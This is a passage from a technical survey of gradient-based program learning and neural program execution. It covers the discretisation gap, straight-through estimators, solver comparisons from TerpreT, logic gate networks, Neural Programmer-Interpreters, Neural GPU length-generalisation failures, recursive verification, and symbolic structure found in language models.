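If a machine takes each step correctly with probability 0.99, and any wrong step ruins the answer, the answer is right with probability $0.99^T$ after $T$ steps. That is 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and about 0.00004 after 1,000. To be right 99% of the time after 1,000 steps, the machine would need to take each step correctly with probability about 0.99999.

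Feser and colleagues give an example of how uncertainty spreads during execution. Their list machine has an instruction that stores a value in the next free memory cell and moves a pointer to the cell after it. Suppose one line stores a 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, and the next line does the same with a 2. The pointer, which started at cell 1, is now at cell 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first cell holds 0, 1 or 2 with the same probabilities. Every later store instruction inherits this uncertainty about where to write. They found that the effect grew with program length and substantially hurt learning.

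The formula $0.99^T$ underestimates the probability of a correct run in two situations. Suppose a loop runs one line 100 times and that line is correct with probability 0.99. A program drawn once from the distribution is then right on every pass with probability 0.99, but the relaxed machine gives 0.37 because it computes as if the line were drawn again on each pass. More importantly, discretisation removes the error completely when the correct option is the most probable one everywhere, because it raises that option's probability to 1, whether it was 0.99 or only 0.6.

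Compounding still matters during training because the loss comes from the relaxed machine. Early on, the correct option may have a probability of only one half at each of 20 choices, so the correct program makes up about a millionth of the mixture. If the other programs produced random numbers from 0 to 7, they would give the right answer one time in eight. Almost all the credit for right answers would then go to wrong programs.

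### Sharpening weakens the gradient

Lowering the softmax temperature $\tau$ brings the mixture closer to a single program. Kim writes the effect on the gradient as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \frac{\delta}{\tau}\; p_j\,(g_j - \bar h)$$

Here $u_j$ and $p_j$ are the score and probability of option $j$, $g_j$ is that option's output, $\bar h$ is the blended output, and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. As the temperature falls, the blend approaches the winning option's output, so $g_j - \bar h$ goes to zero for that option. For every other option, $p_j$ goes to zero.

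Suppose the leading option outputs 0 and has a score of 1, while the correct option outputs 1 and has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the correct option's score is $0.27 \times 0.73 \times \delta$, or about $0.2\,\delta$. At a temperature of 0.1, it is about $0.00045\,\delta$, which is about 430 times smaller.

The logarithmic loss can offset this. When only one choice can produce the right answer, $\delta$ equals $-1/p_j$, so its magnitude grows as fast as $p_j$ shrinks. This is why MULTIPLY still had a gradient of −0.9 at a probability of 0.1 in the earlier example. But very small probabilities make the logarithm overflow, so Gaunt and colleagues replaced $\log x$ with $\log \max(x, \epsilon)$ for a small $\epsilon$, which makes the gradient zero again when $x$ is below $\epsilon$.

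Sharpening is also less harmful on some problems than the formula suggests. Kim trained six-layer networks of logic gates at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0. For the networks that blended their options, accuracy varied across these temperatures by only 1.1 percentage points on handwritten digits, but by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

### Methods for easing the conflict

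The usual schedule starts at a high temperature and lowers it, but at a high temperature gradient descent improves a blend of options rather than the discrete program that will eventually run. The option with the most weight in the blend may not be the best one on its own. High temperatures also slow training, since Kim estimates that the number of steps needed to settle a choice grows in proportion to the temperature.

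An entropy term in the loss works in a similar way. Gaunt and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the entropy of each distribution, $L - \rho_t \sum H(p)$, which favours spreading probability across the options, and reduced $\rho_t$ over time. As long as $\rho_t$ is above zero, the best solution under this loss is more even than the best solution of the original problem. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a study of learning Boolean functions, an entropy term with a fixed weight of 0.1 dominated the loss and the choices stayed diffuse. Letting the weight fall to zero solved the problem. Adding the entropy instead of subtracting it penalises diffuse choices, but it favours whichever option is already ahead.

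Another method is to add random noise to the gradient to help training escape bad solutions. Gaunt and colleagues used noise with variance $\eta/(1+t)^{\gamma}$, which shrinks with the training round $t$. The noise averages to zero, so it does not push the solution in any particular direction. Random restarts have no bias either, but they can require many runs, with an expected 20 at a 5% success rate and 2,500 at 0.04%.

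The straight-through estimator takes a different approach and uses the discrete choice to compute the output and the relaxed one to compute the gradient. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) writes it as

$$h = h_{\text{soft}} + \text{stopgrad}(h_{\text{hard}} - h_{\text{soft}})$$

where stopgrad marks a quantity that the software treats as a constant when it differentiates. The two soft terms cancel in the output, leaving $h_{\text{hard}}$, while the derivative is that of $h_{\text{soft}}$. The machine therefore runs a real program throughout training, so nothing changes at discretisation. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses the same device to learn which earlier results each gate should read, as well as which operation it should perform.

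The resulting gradient is not the true gradient of any function, and it can point the wrong way. Suppose a line must read one of three registers, which hold 0, 1 and 5, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correct value is 1. The blend is 1.3, but the machine outputs 0, so for a squared error $\delta = 2(0-1) = -2$. Kim's formula at a temperature of 1 then gives gradients of 1.3, 0.18 and −1.48. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of the correct register and raises the score of the register holding 5. This happens because the estimator multiplies the error of an output that is too low by the slope of a blend that is already too high. The ordinary gradient of the relaxed machine, with $\delta = 0.6$, would have raised the correct register's score slightly.

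A common variant adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the scores before picking the highest. Each option is then selected with its softmax probability, so less likely options are sometimes selected too. Sampling can also give unbiased gradients, but these gradients are much noisier. A later section explains how this approach works for perception tasks.

### Gradient descent against conventional solvers

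In 2016 Gaunt and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to settle how well gradient descent finds programs. They used their TerpreT language to give the same problem to gradient descent and three conventional methods. The first was integer linear programming, which writes the interpreter as linear constraints on numbers that must be 0 or 1. The second was an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. The third was Sketch, a program-writing system that treats the unknown code as blanks and alternates between proposing values for them and looking for inputs on which the resulting program fails.

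They set 12 tasks, each with 5 to 16 examples, on four machines. The conventional methods ran once per task, without tuning and with a four-hour limit. Plain gradient descent ran from 20 random starts. A second version added noise, an entropy term and a limit on the size of the gradient, and usually ran from 20 starts for each of 120 randomly chosen settings, or 2,400 runs per task. The table gives the share of successful starts for gradient descent, using the best setting for the second version, and the seconds to a solution for the other methods. A dash means that no run succeeded within the limits.

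| Machine and task | Possible programs | Plain gradient descent | Best setting | Linear programming | SMT | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: insert a leading zero | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract one | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | 10¹⁰ | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
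| Circuit: add two bits and a carry | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: add two-bit numbers | 10²² | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic Block: read an array element | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic Block: subtract one from each element | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559 |
| Basic Block: read a linked-list element | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: read an array element | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 11 | 3.8 |
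| Assembly: subtract one from each element | 10²⁰ | – | – | – | – | 69 |
| Assembly: read a linked-list element | 10²⁹ | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Sketch solved all 12 tasks, linear programming and the SMT solver solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. Gradient descent found one program that linear programming and the SMT solver missed, the Basic Block program that subtracts one from each element, but it succeeded in only one of 2,400 runs. At the measured speed, those runs would take about 45 days of computing, while Sketch took nine minutes. Gaunt and colleagues note that Sketch's preparatory work makes it slower than the bare SMT solver on small tasks but lets it finish the large ones.

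Length can't be the main reason training fails on the circuits, because they have no loops and need only four to eight steps. With five times as much training, one run in 2,400 learned the conditional swap and three learned to add two bits and a carry.

To explain this, Gaunt and colleagues built a simpler puzzle, a ring of $K$ unknown bits in which the first bit is 0 and every pair of neighbours has to be equal. A person would go round the ring and fill in zeros. Gradient descent starts from random probabilities, and neighbouring bits quickly settle on the same value, some groups on 0 and others on 1. A bit between two such groups is pushed equally towards 0 and 1, so it stops at 0.5. The bits inside each group are already certain, so their gradient has vanished. No small change improves the result, and training stops at a wrong answer, called a local optimum. They proved that the puzzle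 has at least $2^{(K-1)/2}$ of these local optima.

| Number of bits | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Average over all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Noise and the other aids help on small rings but not on the largest, and at 64 bits they work only with one lucky setting.

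In the main comparison, each task used the smallest machine that could solve it, which favoured the solvers because gradient descent does better with spare parts. When learning a NAND gate (the opposite of AND), gradient descent succeeded from 36% of starts with two gates and two wires, and from 60% with three of each. Spare parts also raised its success rate on the circuit that adds two bits and a carry, but they slowed Sketch down. They probably help gradient descent because fewer points in a larger space of solutions are dead ends in every direction. The unneeded gates can be deleted afterwards.

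Gaunt and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is inferior to constraint solving when the task is only to find a program that fits clean examples. They saw more promise for gradient descent in tasks that also involve images or text, which the solvers can't handle.

### Language features that make the search easier

Feser and colleagues asked whether the design of the language contributed to the problem. They started with an assembly-like machine for lists and added features from functional programming, in which programs combine functions and avoid overwriting data. Each feature removes a choice that gradient descent would otherwise have to make, along with the blur caused by uncertainty about it.

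- The machine reserves one memory cell for each time step, whether or not the step uses it. The pointer in the earlier example can then no longer blur.
- Built-in loops over a list replace jumps, so that the machine always knows which line it is on. In a stronger version, the program chooses from ready-made patterns, such as applying a function to each element or building up a total.
- Each instruction writes to its own register, which never changes afterwards. Without this rule, many random starts overwrote the input before using it.
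- Integers, memory addresses and true/false values have separate storage, so a program cannot add an address to a number. The team had first tried a penalty for such errors, which made no difference.

They ran each version 300 times per task, with five examples per run. A run counted as successful if the discretised program was right on all five examples and on 25 new ones. The table shows the success rates on three simple tasks.

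| Machine | Length of a list | Reverse a list | Sum of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps, with or without reserved memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Built-in loop | 16% | 86% | 33% |
| Ready-made patterns | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Patterns and separate types | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Patterns and unchanging registers | 100% | 46% | 88% |
| Patterns, types and unchanging registers | 100% | 48% | 92% |

Structured loops mattered most, since nothing worked without them. How much the other features helped depended on the task, and the plain loop was best for reversing a list. Allowing longer programs raised the number of candidates from about 10⁷ to 10²⁰, and the full version's success rate fell from 48% to 18% on reversing and from 92% to 38% on summing.

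On the full set of 13 tasks, a conventional search program called λ² solved ten, typically within milliseconds. The full version of the differentiable language also solved ten, each at least once, but it succeeded in more than half its runs on only three. Gradient descent solved three tasks that λ² missed. The clearest case was finding the second-to-last element of a list, where the plain-loop machine succeeded in 23% of runs.

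When training reached zero loss in these experiments, the discretised program was almost always correct. Failures usually occurred because training got stuck. Much larger networks, trained on noisy data that no small program fits perfectly, tend to train successfully but lose accuracy when discretised.

### Logic gate networks and the discretisation gap

A logic gate network is in effect a long program without loops. Each node reads two earlier results and applies one of the 16 logical operations on two bits, such as AND or XOR. The nodes in the last layer are split into groups, one per category, and the network predicts the category whose group outputs the most ones. The trained network needs no multiplication and runs very quickly on simple hardware. During training, each operation is replaced by a smooth function (AND becomes $a \cdot b$), and each node outputs a softmax-weighted average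 of all 16.

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on CIFAR-10. The standard one has 12 layers of 256,000 nodes, which allows about $10^{3{,}700{,}000}$ programs. Discretisation lowered accuracy by about 3%, and this gap was larger in deeper networks. Almost half of the nodes, mostly in the early layers, had barely moved from their random starting distributions. Using the straight-through estimator with Gumbel noise shrank the gap by 98%. All nodes then settled on an operation, and training reached the same accuracy in less than a quarter of the time.

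They credited the noise, which in their analysis steers training towards solutions where small changes in the scores matter little. Kim tested this by training networks that blended their options and networks that ran a single one, each with and without noise. The table shows the largest gap during training at a temperature of 2.0, on digit images reduced to black and white, and the lowest accuracy across the five temperatures Kim tried.

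| Output during training | Noise | Largest gap (digits, points) | Lowest accuracy (digits) | Lowest accuracy (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | no | 24 | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Blend | yes | 40 | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| Single option | no | 0 | 97.1% | 50.9% |
| Single option | yes | 1.1 | 51.0% | 18.9% |
| Single option, adaptive temperature | no | 0 | 98.1% | 57.6% |
| Single option, adaptive temperature | yes | 2.2 | 98.2% | 58.0% |

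Noise widened the gap in the blended networks, so it was running a single option that narrowed it. The noise also caused a collapse at low temperatures, because the estimator then gives almost all of the gradient to whichever option the noise selected, and a poor early selection reinforces itself. Kim's remedy, CAGE, uses a temperature that affects only the gradient and falls from about 3.0 towards 0.5 as the nodes become more confident. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already used separate temperatures for the output and the gradient, which kept more of the 16 operations in use.

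Closing the gap improved accuracy less than the table may suggest. Kim also reports the range of each method's accuracy across temperatures, and adding that range to the lowest score puts every method's best CIFAR-10 result, including the ordinary blend's, between 58.0% and 58.6%. The gaps on the digits were also mostly temporary, and the ordinary blend's was at most 0.6 points at the end of training. On these six-layer networks, the main advantage of the new methods is that they need less temperature tuning. However, *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that adding layers still lowers accuracy in the standard design, and attributes this to using a separate score for each of the 16 operations. A more compact description of each gate cut the model to a quarter of its size and needed 8.5 times fewer training steps.

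Running a single option can also fail where the task demands an exact answer. In the Boolean experiments of *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, the straight-through estimator with noise settled early on a wrong set of operations and stayed at 88.5% accuracy, while a soft method with a falling temperature reached 100%. An image classifier with thousands of nodes can still work after some poor choices, but they usually make a short logical formula wrong.

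Gerlach points out that a network with no discretisation gap may still be far from the best discrete network, and tried to use gradients to choose better gates. The method predicts the effect of fixing a node to a given gate by multiplying the slope of the loss at the node by the change in output that the gate would cause. The predictions were good for the most probable gate, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but poor for the gate with the best predicted effect, where the correlation was negative in six of the eight layers. The most probable gate hardly changes the node's output, with a median squared change of about three millionths. The gate with the best predicted effect changes it by 0.42, and the slope at the starting point does not reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

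Gerlach therefore used the predictions only to decide when to fix each node to its most probable gate. This gave 66.3% accuracy on the smallest CIFAR-10 network, compared with 64.6% for discretising after training and 63.3% for CAGE. Fixing every node at once, two thirds of the way through training, gave 66.4%.

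## Training networks to execute programs, and testing them on longer inputs

In the machines described so far, a person usually wrote the interpreter and training adjusted the program. Researchers have also tried the reverse, training a neural network to do the interpreter's job. The network must choose the right operation at every step, including in runs far longer than any in its training data.

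### Neural Programmer-Interpreters

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained one network to run 21 small programs. Its core is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Each program is a learned vector, stored in a memory next to another learned vector that serves as its key.

At step $t$ the core receives the vector $p_t$ of the running program, its own previous hidden state, and an encoding $s_t$ of the program's arguments and the visible part of the data. From the new hidden state it produces three outputs, which are the probability that the program has finished, a key $k_t$ for the next program to call, and the arguments for that call:

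$$h_t = f_{\text{lstm}}(s_t, p_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \; M^{\text{key}}_i \cdot k_t$$

The memory returns the single program $i^*$ whose key $M^{\text{key}}_i$ best matches the key the network produced, whereas a Neural Turing Machine reads a weighted average of its memory. The system then saves the current program and its hidden state on a stack and starts the new program with a hidden state of zeros. When the predicted probability that the program has finished passes 0.5, the system returns to the caller and restores its hidden state.

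For addition, the network uses a scratch pad with four rows, which hold the two numbers, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the core receives only the four cells under the pointers. When the network adds 96 and 125, the pointers start in the rightmost column, where the digits are 6 and 5, and the core starts running ADD. It outputs a key that matches ADD1, the program for adding one column. ADD1 writes a 1 in the answer row, since 6 + 5 = 11, and calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer one column left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back. ADD then resumes and calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left.

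| Column | Digits | Incoming carry | ADD1 writes | Calls CARRY? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 and 5 | none | 1 | yes |
| Tens | 9 and 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Hundreds | blank and 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

No digits remain after the third column, so ADD ends with 221 in the answer row. The run takes nine program calls and 21 elementary actions. The scratch pad is ordinary memory that stores exact digits, so the network mainly has to learn the order of the calls and how to handle a single column, as in the Forth addition sketch.

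Reed and de Freitas trained the network on execution traces. At each step, the trace gives the correct next program, its arguments and whether to stop, and gradient descent raises the probability of those outputs. During training the system follows the recorded trace whatever the network outputs, so no gradient has to pass through the scratch pad or the choice of program. This avoids the conflict between exact execution and useful gradients, but producing the traces requires a working program.

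After training on additions of 1 to 20 digits, the network added correctly in every test up to 3,000 digits, the longest length tried. When trained on 1,216 traces of bubble sort, with lists of 2 to 20 digits, it could sort lists only up to about 60. On longer lists, its sweeps ran for the wrong number of steps, which suggests a problem with counting. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25. Training on traces also took fewer examples. The network sorted lists of 20 almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the ordinary LSTM needed more than 250.

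The network could learn a new program without losing accuracy on the old ones. Reed and de Freitas froze all the weights and trained only two new program vectors, for a program that finds the largest number by sorting the list and moving to its end. The new program worked perfectly. A person still chose the elementary actions, whereas Macfarlane and colleagues' system, covered in the next section, learns its own instruction set.

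### The Neural GPU and its hidden failures

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network on input-output pairs, without execution traces. The Neural GPU keeps its state in a grid that is four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. It writes the input symbols along one edge, then updates all the cells at once, as many times as there are symbols. Each layer of the update computes a cell's new value from the cell and its immediate neighbours. The network uses the same weights, about 30,000, at every cell and every step, so it can run on inputs of any length.

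Each update blends a cell's old value with a newly computed one:

$$s \leftarrow u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tilde{s}$$

The gate $u$ controls how much of the old value stays. Standard gates never quite reach 1, so small losses compound over many steps, as they do in a relaxed machine. Kaiser and Sutskever stretched the gate function and cut it off at 0 and 1 so a cell can keep its value exactly, which helped slightly. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) later identified hard cut-offs, along with an added training penalty for saturation, as the key to good generalisation. All the trained models in that version handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1% error.

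The table shows the share of binary additions that each original network got completely right after training on numbers of up to 20 bits. The stack network is a recurrent network with an added stack.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

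The Neural GPU also scored 100% on multiplication at every length up to 2,000 bits, while the LSTM couldn't learn the 20-bit training examples. These are the best results from 729 training runs with different settings and random starts. Usually only a few of those runs generalised to 2,000 bits.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) found that even networks that were right on more than 99% of long random additions failed when a carry had to travel a long way, as in 99,999,999 + 1. In decimal addition, a carry continues through a column only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Most networks became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than 6 digits in decimal, or 20 bits in binary. Carries that long have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in random numbers, so random training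 and test data would normally not include them. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits, but not 30.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starts and measured the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. They roughly extrapolated that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

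Networks that almost always multiplied random 100-digit numbers correctly could get 2 × 2 right but fail if each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. Averaging several networks could fix these errors, because each network failed on different pairs, but it didn't fix the errors on long carries, where all of them failed.

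### Recursion and a proof for every length

After these results, even a perfect score on long random inputs was weak evidence that a network had learned an algorithm. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) found a way to prove that it had in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. They kept the Neural Programmer-Interpreter and changed only the training traces, so that programs call themselves.

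In the original version, ADD loops. It calls ADD1 and LSHIFT for each column and carries its hidden state through the whole loop. After 5,000 columns, the state has been updated thousands of times, and nobody can be sure that it will still produce the right call without running the network at that length. No set of tests can cover every length. In the recursive version, ADD calls ADD1, LSHIFT, and then itself. Each new call starts with a hidden state of zeros, so it has no information about how many columns came before.

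The proof works by induction and has two parts:

- **Base case.** When no digits are left, ADD must stop.
- **Reduction step.** When there are digits, ADD must process one column correctly, move the pointers, and call itself on the rest.

If both parts are right, the network can add numbers with one column. It can then add numbers with two, because it processes one column correctly and is left with a one-column problem, and the same argument extends to any length. The two parts can be tested on a finite set of cases, because each call to ADD runs for a fixed number of steps and involves at most two neighbouring columns, and each cell can hold only a few symbols. Cai and colleagues found that 20,181 addition problems cover every case, roughly the number expected from 10,000 combinations of four digits, each with and without an incoming carry. The trained network produced the correct trace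 on all of them.

The table compares ordinary and recursive traces of the same training problems.

| Task | Training problems | Test size | Ordinary traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | up to 5,000 digits | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100, up to 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100, up to 2 numbers | 90 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 numbers | 20 numbers | 30% | 100% |
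| Quicksort | 4, with 5 numbers | 70 numbers | 0% | 100% |
| Ordering a graph | 1, with 5 nodes | 70 nodes | 0% | 100% |

Every loop has to be recursive. When only the outermost loop of bubble sort was recursive, accuracy was 23% on lists of three numbers and 0% on lists of eight.

The proof for sorting applies to a network that does less of the work than the original one. In the original bubble sort, the network received the two numbers under the pointers, which created far more cases to check. Cai and colleagues verified a variant in which the network receives from the scratch pad only whether the left number is less than or equal to the right one. This leaves so few cases that a single list of ten numbers covers them all, but the network learns only which operation comes next and never compares numbers itself. The method also needs a limited set of possible inputs. Cai and colleagues note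 that it would not work directly on images of handwritten digits, because there are far too many to check.

The recursive version still needs full execution traces. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) removed that requirement. Its system receives a list of programs to learn and a test for whether each has finished correctly, and it finds the steps with a tree search based on the game-playing system AlphaZero. The trained network did much better when it used the search at test time than when it chose each step directly.

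### Learning the algorithm or only the answer

Most recent research on this problem falls under neural algorithmic reasoning, a research programme that began in 2021. Its standard test is the CLRS benchmark, a collection of 30 classic algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, explain how it works. A graph, with one node for each number in the list or each point on the map, represents the problem. At every step the network passes messages between nodes and updates a vector at each one. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for longer on larger graphs. The training data include the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, and the loss penalises mistakes in both the hints and the final output:

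$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_t L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

Hints serve the same purpose as execution traces, but they don't guarantee that the network follows the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the benchmark's official baseline on insertion sort, which takes one number at a time and moves it left to its place among the numbers already sorted. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss hardly changed. They then applied the network's output decoder, normally used only at the end, to its vectors after every step. On 64 test lists of 16 numbers, the real algorithm always finished at step 14 or 15. The network's vectors decoded to a fully sorted list for 13 of the 64 after step 3, 32 after step 4, and 52 after step 10. The network had therefore learned some other way to sort and made little use of the hints.

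One way to prevent this is to restrict what the network can carry from step to step. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) requires each node to be in one of a fixed set of states, makes attention pick a single source instead of blending several, and passes numerical values separately from the states. This makes the network much closer to an ordinary program. A larger graph takes more steps, but each node still moves between the same few states, so it never reaches one that training didn't cover. The networks had perfect test scores on several algorithms and were guaranteed to be correct on any input. One network could run all of these algorithms.

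Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this approach to insertion sort. Their network represents the numbers as a chain of nodes and labels three positions: the number being inserted, its left neighbour, and the end of the part currently being sorted. One component swaps the numbers, and another updates the labels. After each step, the network replaces every node's vector with the vector for a definite state, so small errors don't accumulate. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers.

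However, besides the restrictions, the network needed extra training labels for the overall state of the insertion loop. Without them, it failed even on lists of 16. Insertion sort takes only a few lines to write by hand, and the researchers had built much of it into the network's structure and training labels. The experiment helps show how much knowledge of an algorithm training needs, but the method isn't a practical way to sort.

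### A proof that training finds exact rules

The checks by Cai and colleagues apply to one trained network at a time. In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove in advance that training a network with two layers of weights will succeed, with high probability, on four tasks. These are rearranging bits, binary addition, binary multiplication, and executing "subtract and branch if negative", an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is negative. Given enough memory, any computation can be written as a program using only this instruction, so a network that executes it exactly is a learned interpreter.

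The training set does not consist of whole sums. It contains small rules, which the authors call templates, that each apply to a few bits. To add two numbers $p$ and $q$, the network keeps their bits and a row of carry bits, and each position $i$ has four rules:

- If $p_i$ is 0 and $q_i$ is 1, set $p_i$ to 1.
- If $p_i$ is 1 and $q_i$ is 0, set $p_i$ to 1.
- If both are 1, set the carry $c_i$ to 1.
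- If $c_i$ is 1, move it to $q_{i+1}$, or keep it if this is the last position.

Any bit that no rule sets becomes 0. For 2 + 3, or 10 + 11 in binary, the right-hand bits are 0 and 1, so $p_1$ becomes 1. The left-hand bits are both 1, so $c_2$ becomes 1 and $p_2$ becomes 0. The bits $c_2$, $p_2$ and $p_1$ form the answer 101, which is 5. Longer carries need more rounds, up to twice the number of bits. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

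The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory of networks with infinitely many hidden units. In this limit, the average output of a trained network has an exact formula. Here it is a weighted sum of the training answers, with a positive weight $w^1$ for each rule that matches the input and a small negative or zero weight $w^0$ for each rule that doesn't. An output bit that should be 1 gets one contribution of $w^1$ and one of $w^0$ from every non-matching rule that would also have set it. The total is positive as long as

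$$\text{number of such rules} < -\frac{w^1}{w^0}$$

For addition, the right-hand side is at least 4, and there is never more than one such rule. When a bit should be 0, the total is zero or negative. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and all others to 0 therefore gives exactly the right answer. Errors don't build up because the system rounds its outputs after every step.

The proof assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that the training examples are encoded so that no two overlap. Each network's output varies with its random starting weights, so the method averages many separately trained networks, and the number needed grows with the square of the number of bits. Someone also has to break the algorithm into separate rules beforehand, which is even more help than an execution trace provides. Each network handles a fixed number of bits, so longer numbers require training a new one.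 The proof therefore guarantees correct results on inputs of that length that were not in the training data, but not on longer inputs. The paper's experiments tested the required number of networks only on the simplest task, rearranging bits, using networks with 50,000 hidden units.

A transformer's weights can also be calculated directly, without training. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) does this for a transformer that executes 22 kinds of instruction. A later section covers such compiled weights, and experiments with a compiler called ALTA on whether training can find a program for parity (whether a list has an odd number of ones).

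### Symbolic structure that nobody built in

The networks that succeeded on long inputs all had some symbolic structure built in, such as a scratch pad, a call stack, discrete states or hand-written rules. Large language models have none of this built in, yet they can do short calculations and follow short programs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that such networks develop an approximate version of symbolic structure on their own.

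Their method tries to replace a network's internal vectors with a formula. It treats an input as a set of fillers (the symbols) and roles (their positions), and gives each filler and each role its own vector. Simply adding the filler vectors would lose the order. If 3 has the vector (2, 1) and 5 has (0, 3), the sum is (2, 4) for both "3, 5" and "5, 3". The formula instead multiplies each filler by its role to get a table of numbers, and then adds the tables. With (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second, "3, 5" becomes

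$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column now holds the vector for 3 and the second holds the vector for 5, while "5, 3" gives the same columns in the opposite order. The full formula, called a tensor product representation, also stretches and shifts the result to match the network's own vectors:

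$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the filler and role vectors, and $W$ and $b$ apply the stretching and shifting. The researchers choose the roles, and gradient descent finds the numbers that bring $E$ as close as possible to the network's vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

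They first tested small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks gave the right output from the formula's vectors at least 97% of the time on average, for all three tasks and all four network designs. A scheme that defined each role by the neighbouring letters did worse, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the formula's success was not simply due to having many adjustable numbers.

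The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic puzzles, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. In every layer, vectors computed with the formula replaced the model's own vectors for the variable part of the input. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The team could also edit part of an input by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

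The formula describes how the model stores its input. It adds up one contribution per token and has no separate term for an intermediate result, such as the product in the example above. The model's weights still have to compute the answer from these vectors.

These results weaken the claim that designers must build symbols into a network, because the structure appeared in several designs without explicit symbols. McCoy and colleagues also argue that a symbol system inside a neural network has advantages, since gradient descent can train it and it may cope better with noise.

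But they think that networks approach symbolic behaviour without fully reaching it, and cite the imperfect edits as evidence. A separate test provides more evidence. In it, a small network tried to reconstruct a sentence from the language model's vector for the full stop at the end. It was right 71% of the time with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% of the time with the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors.

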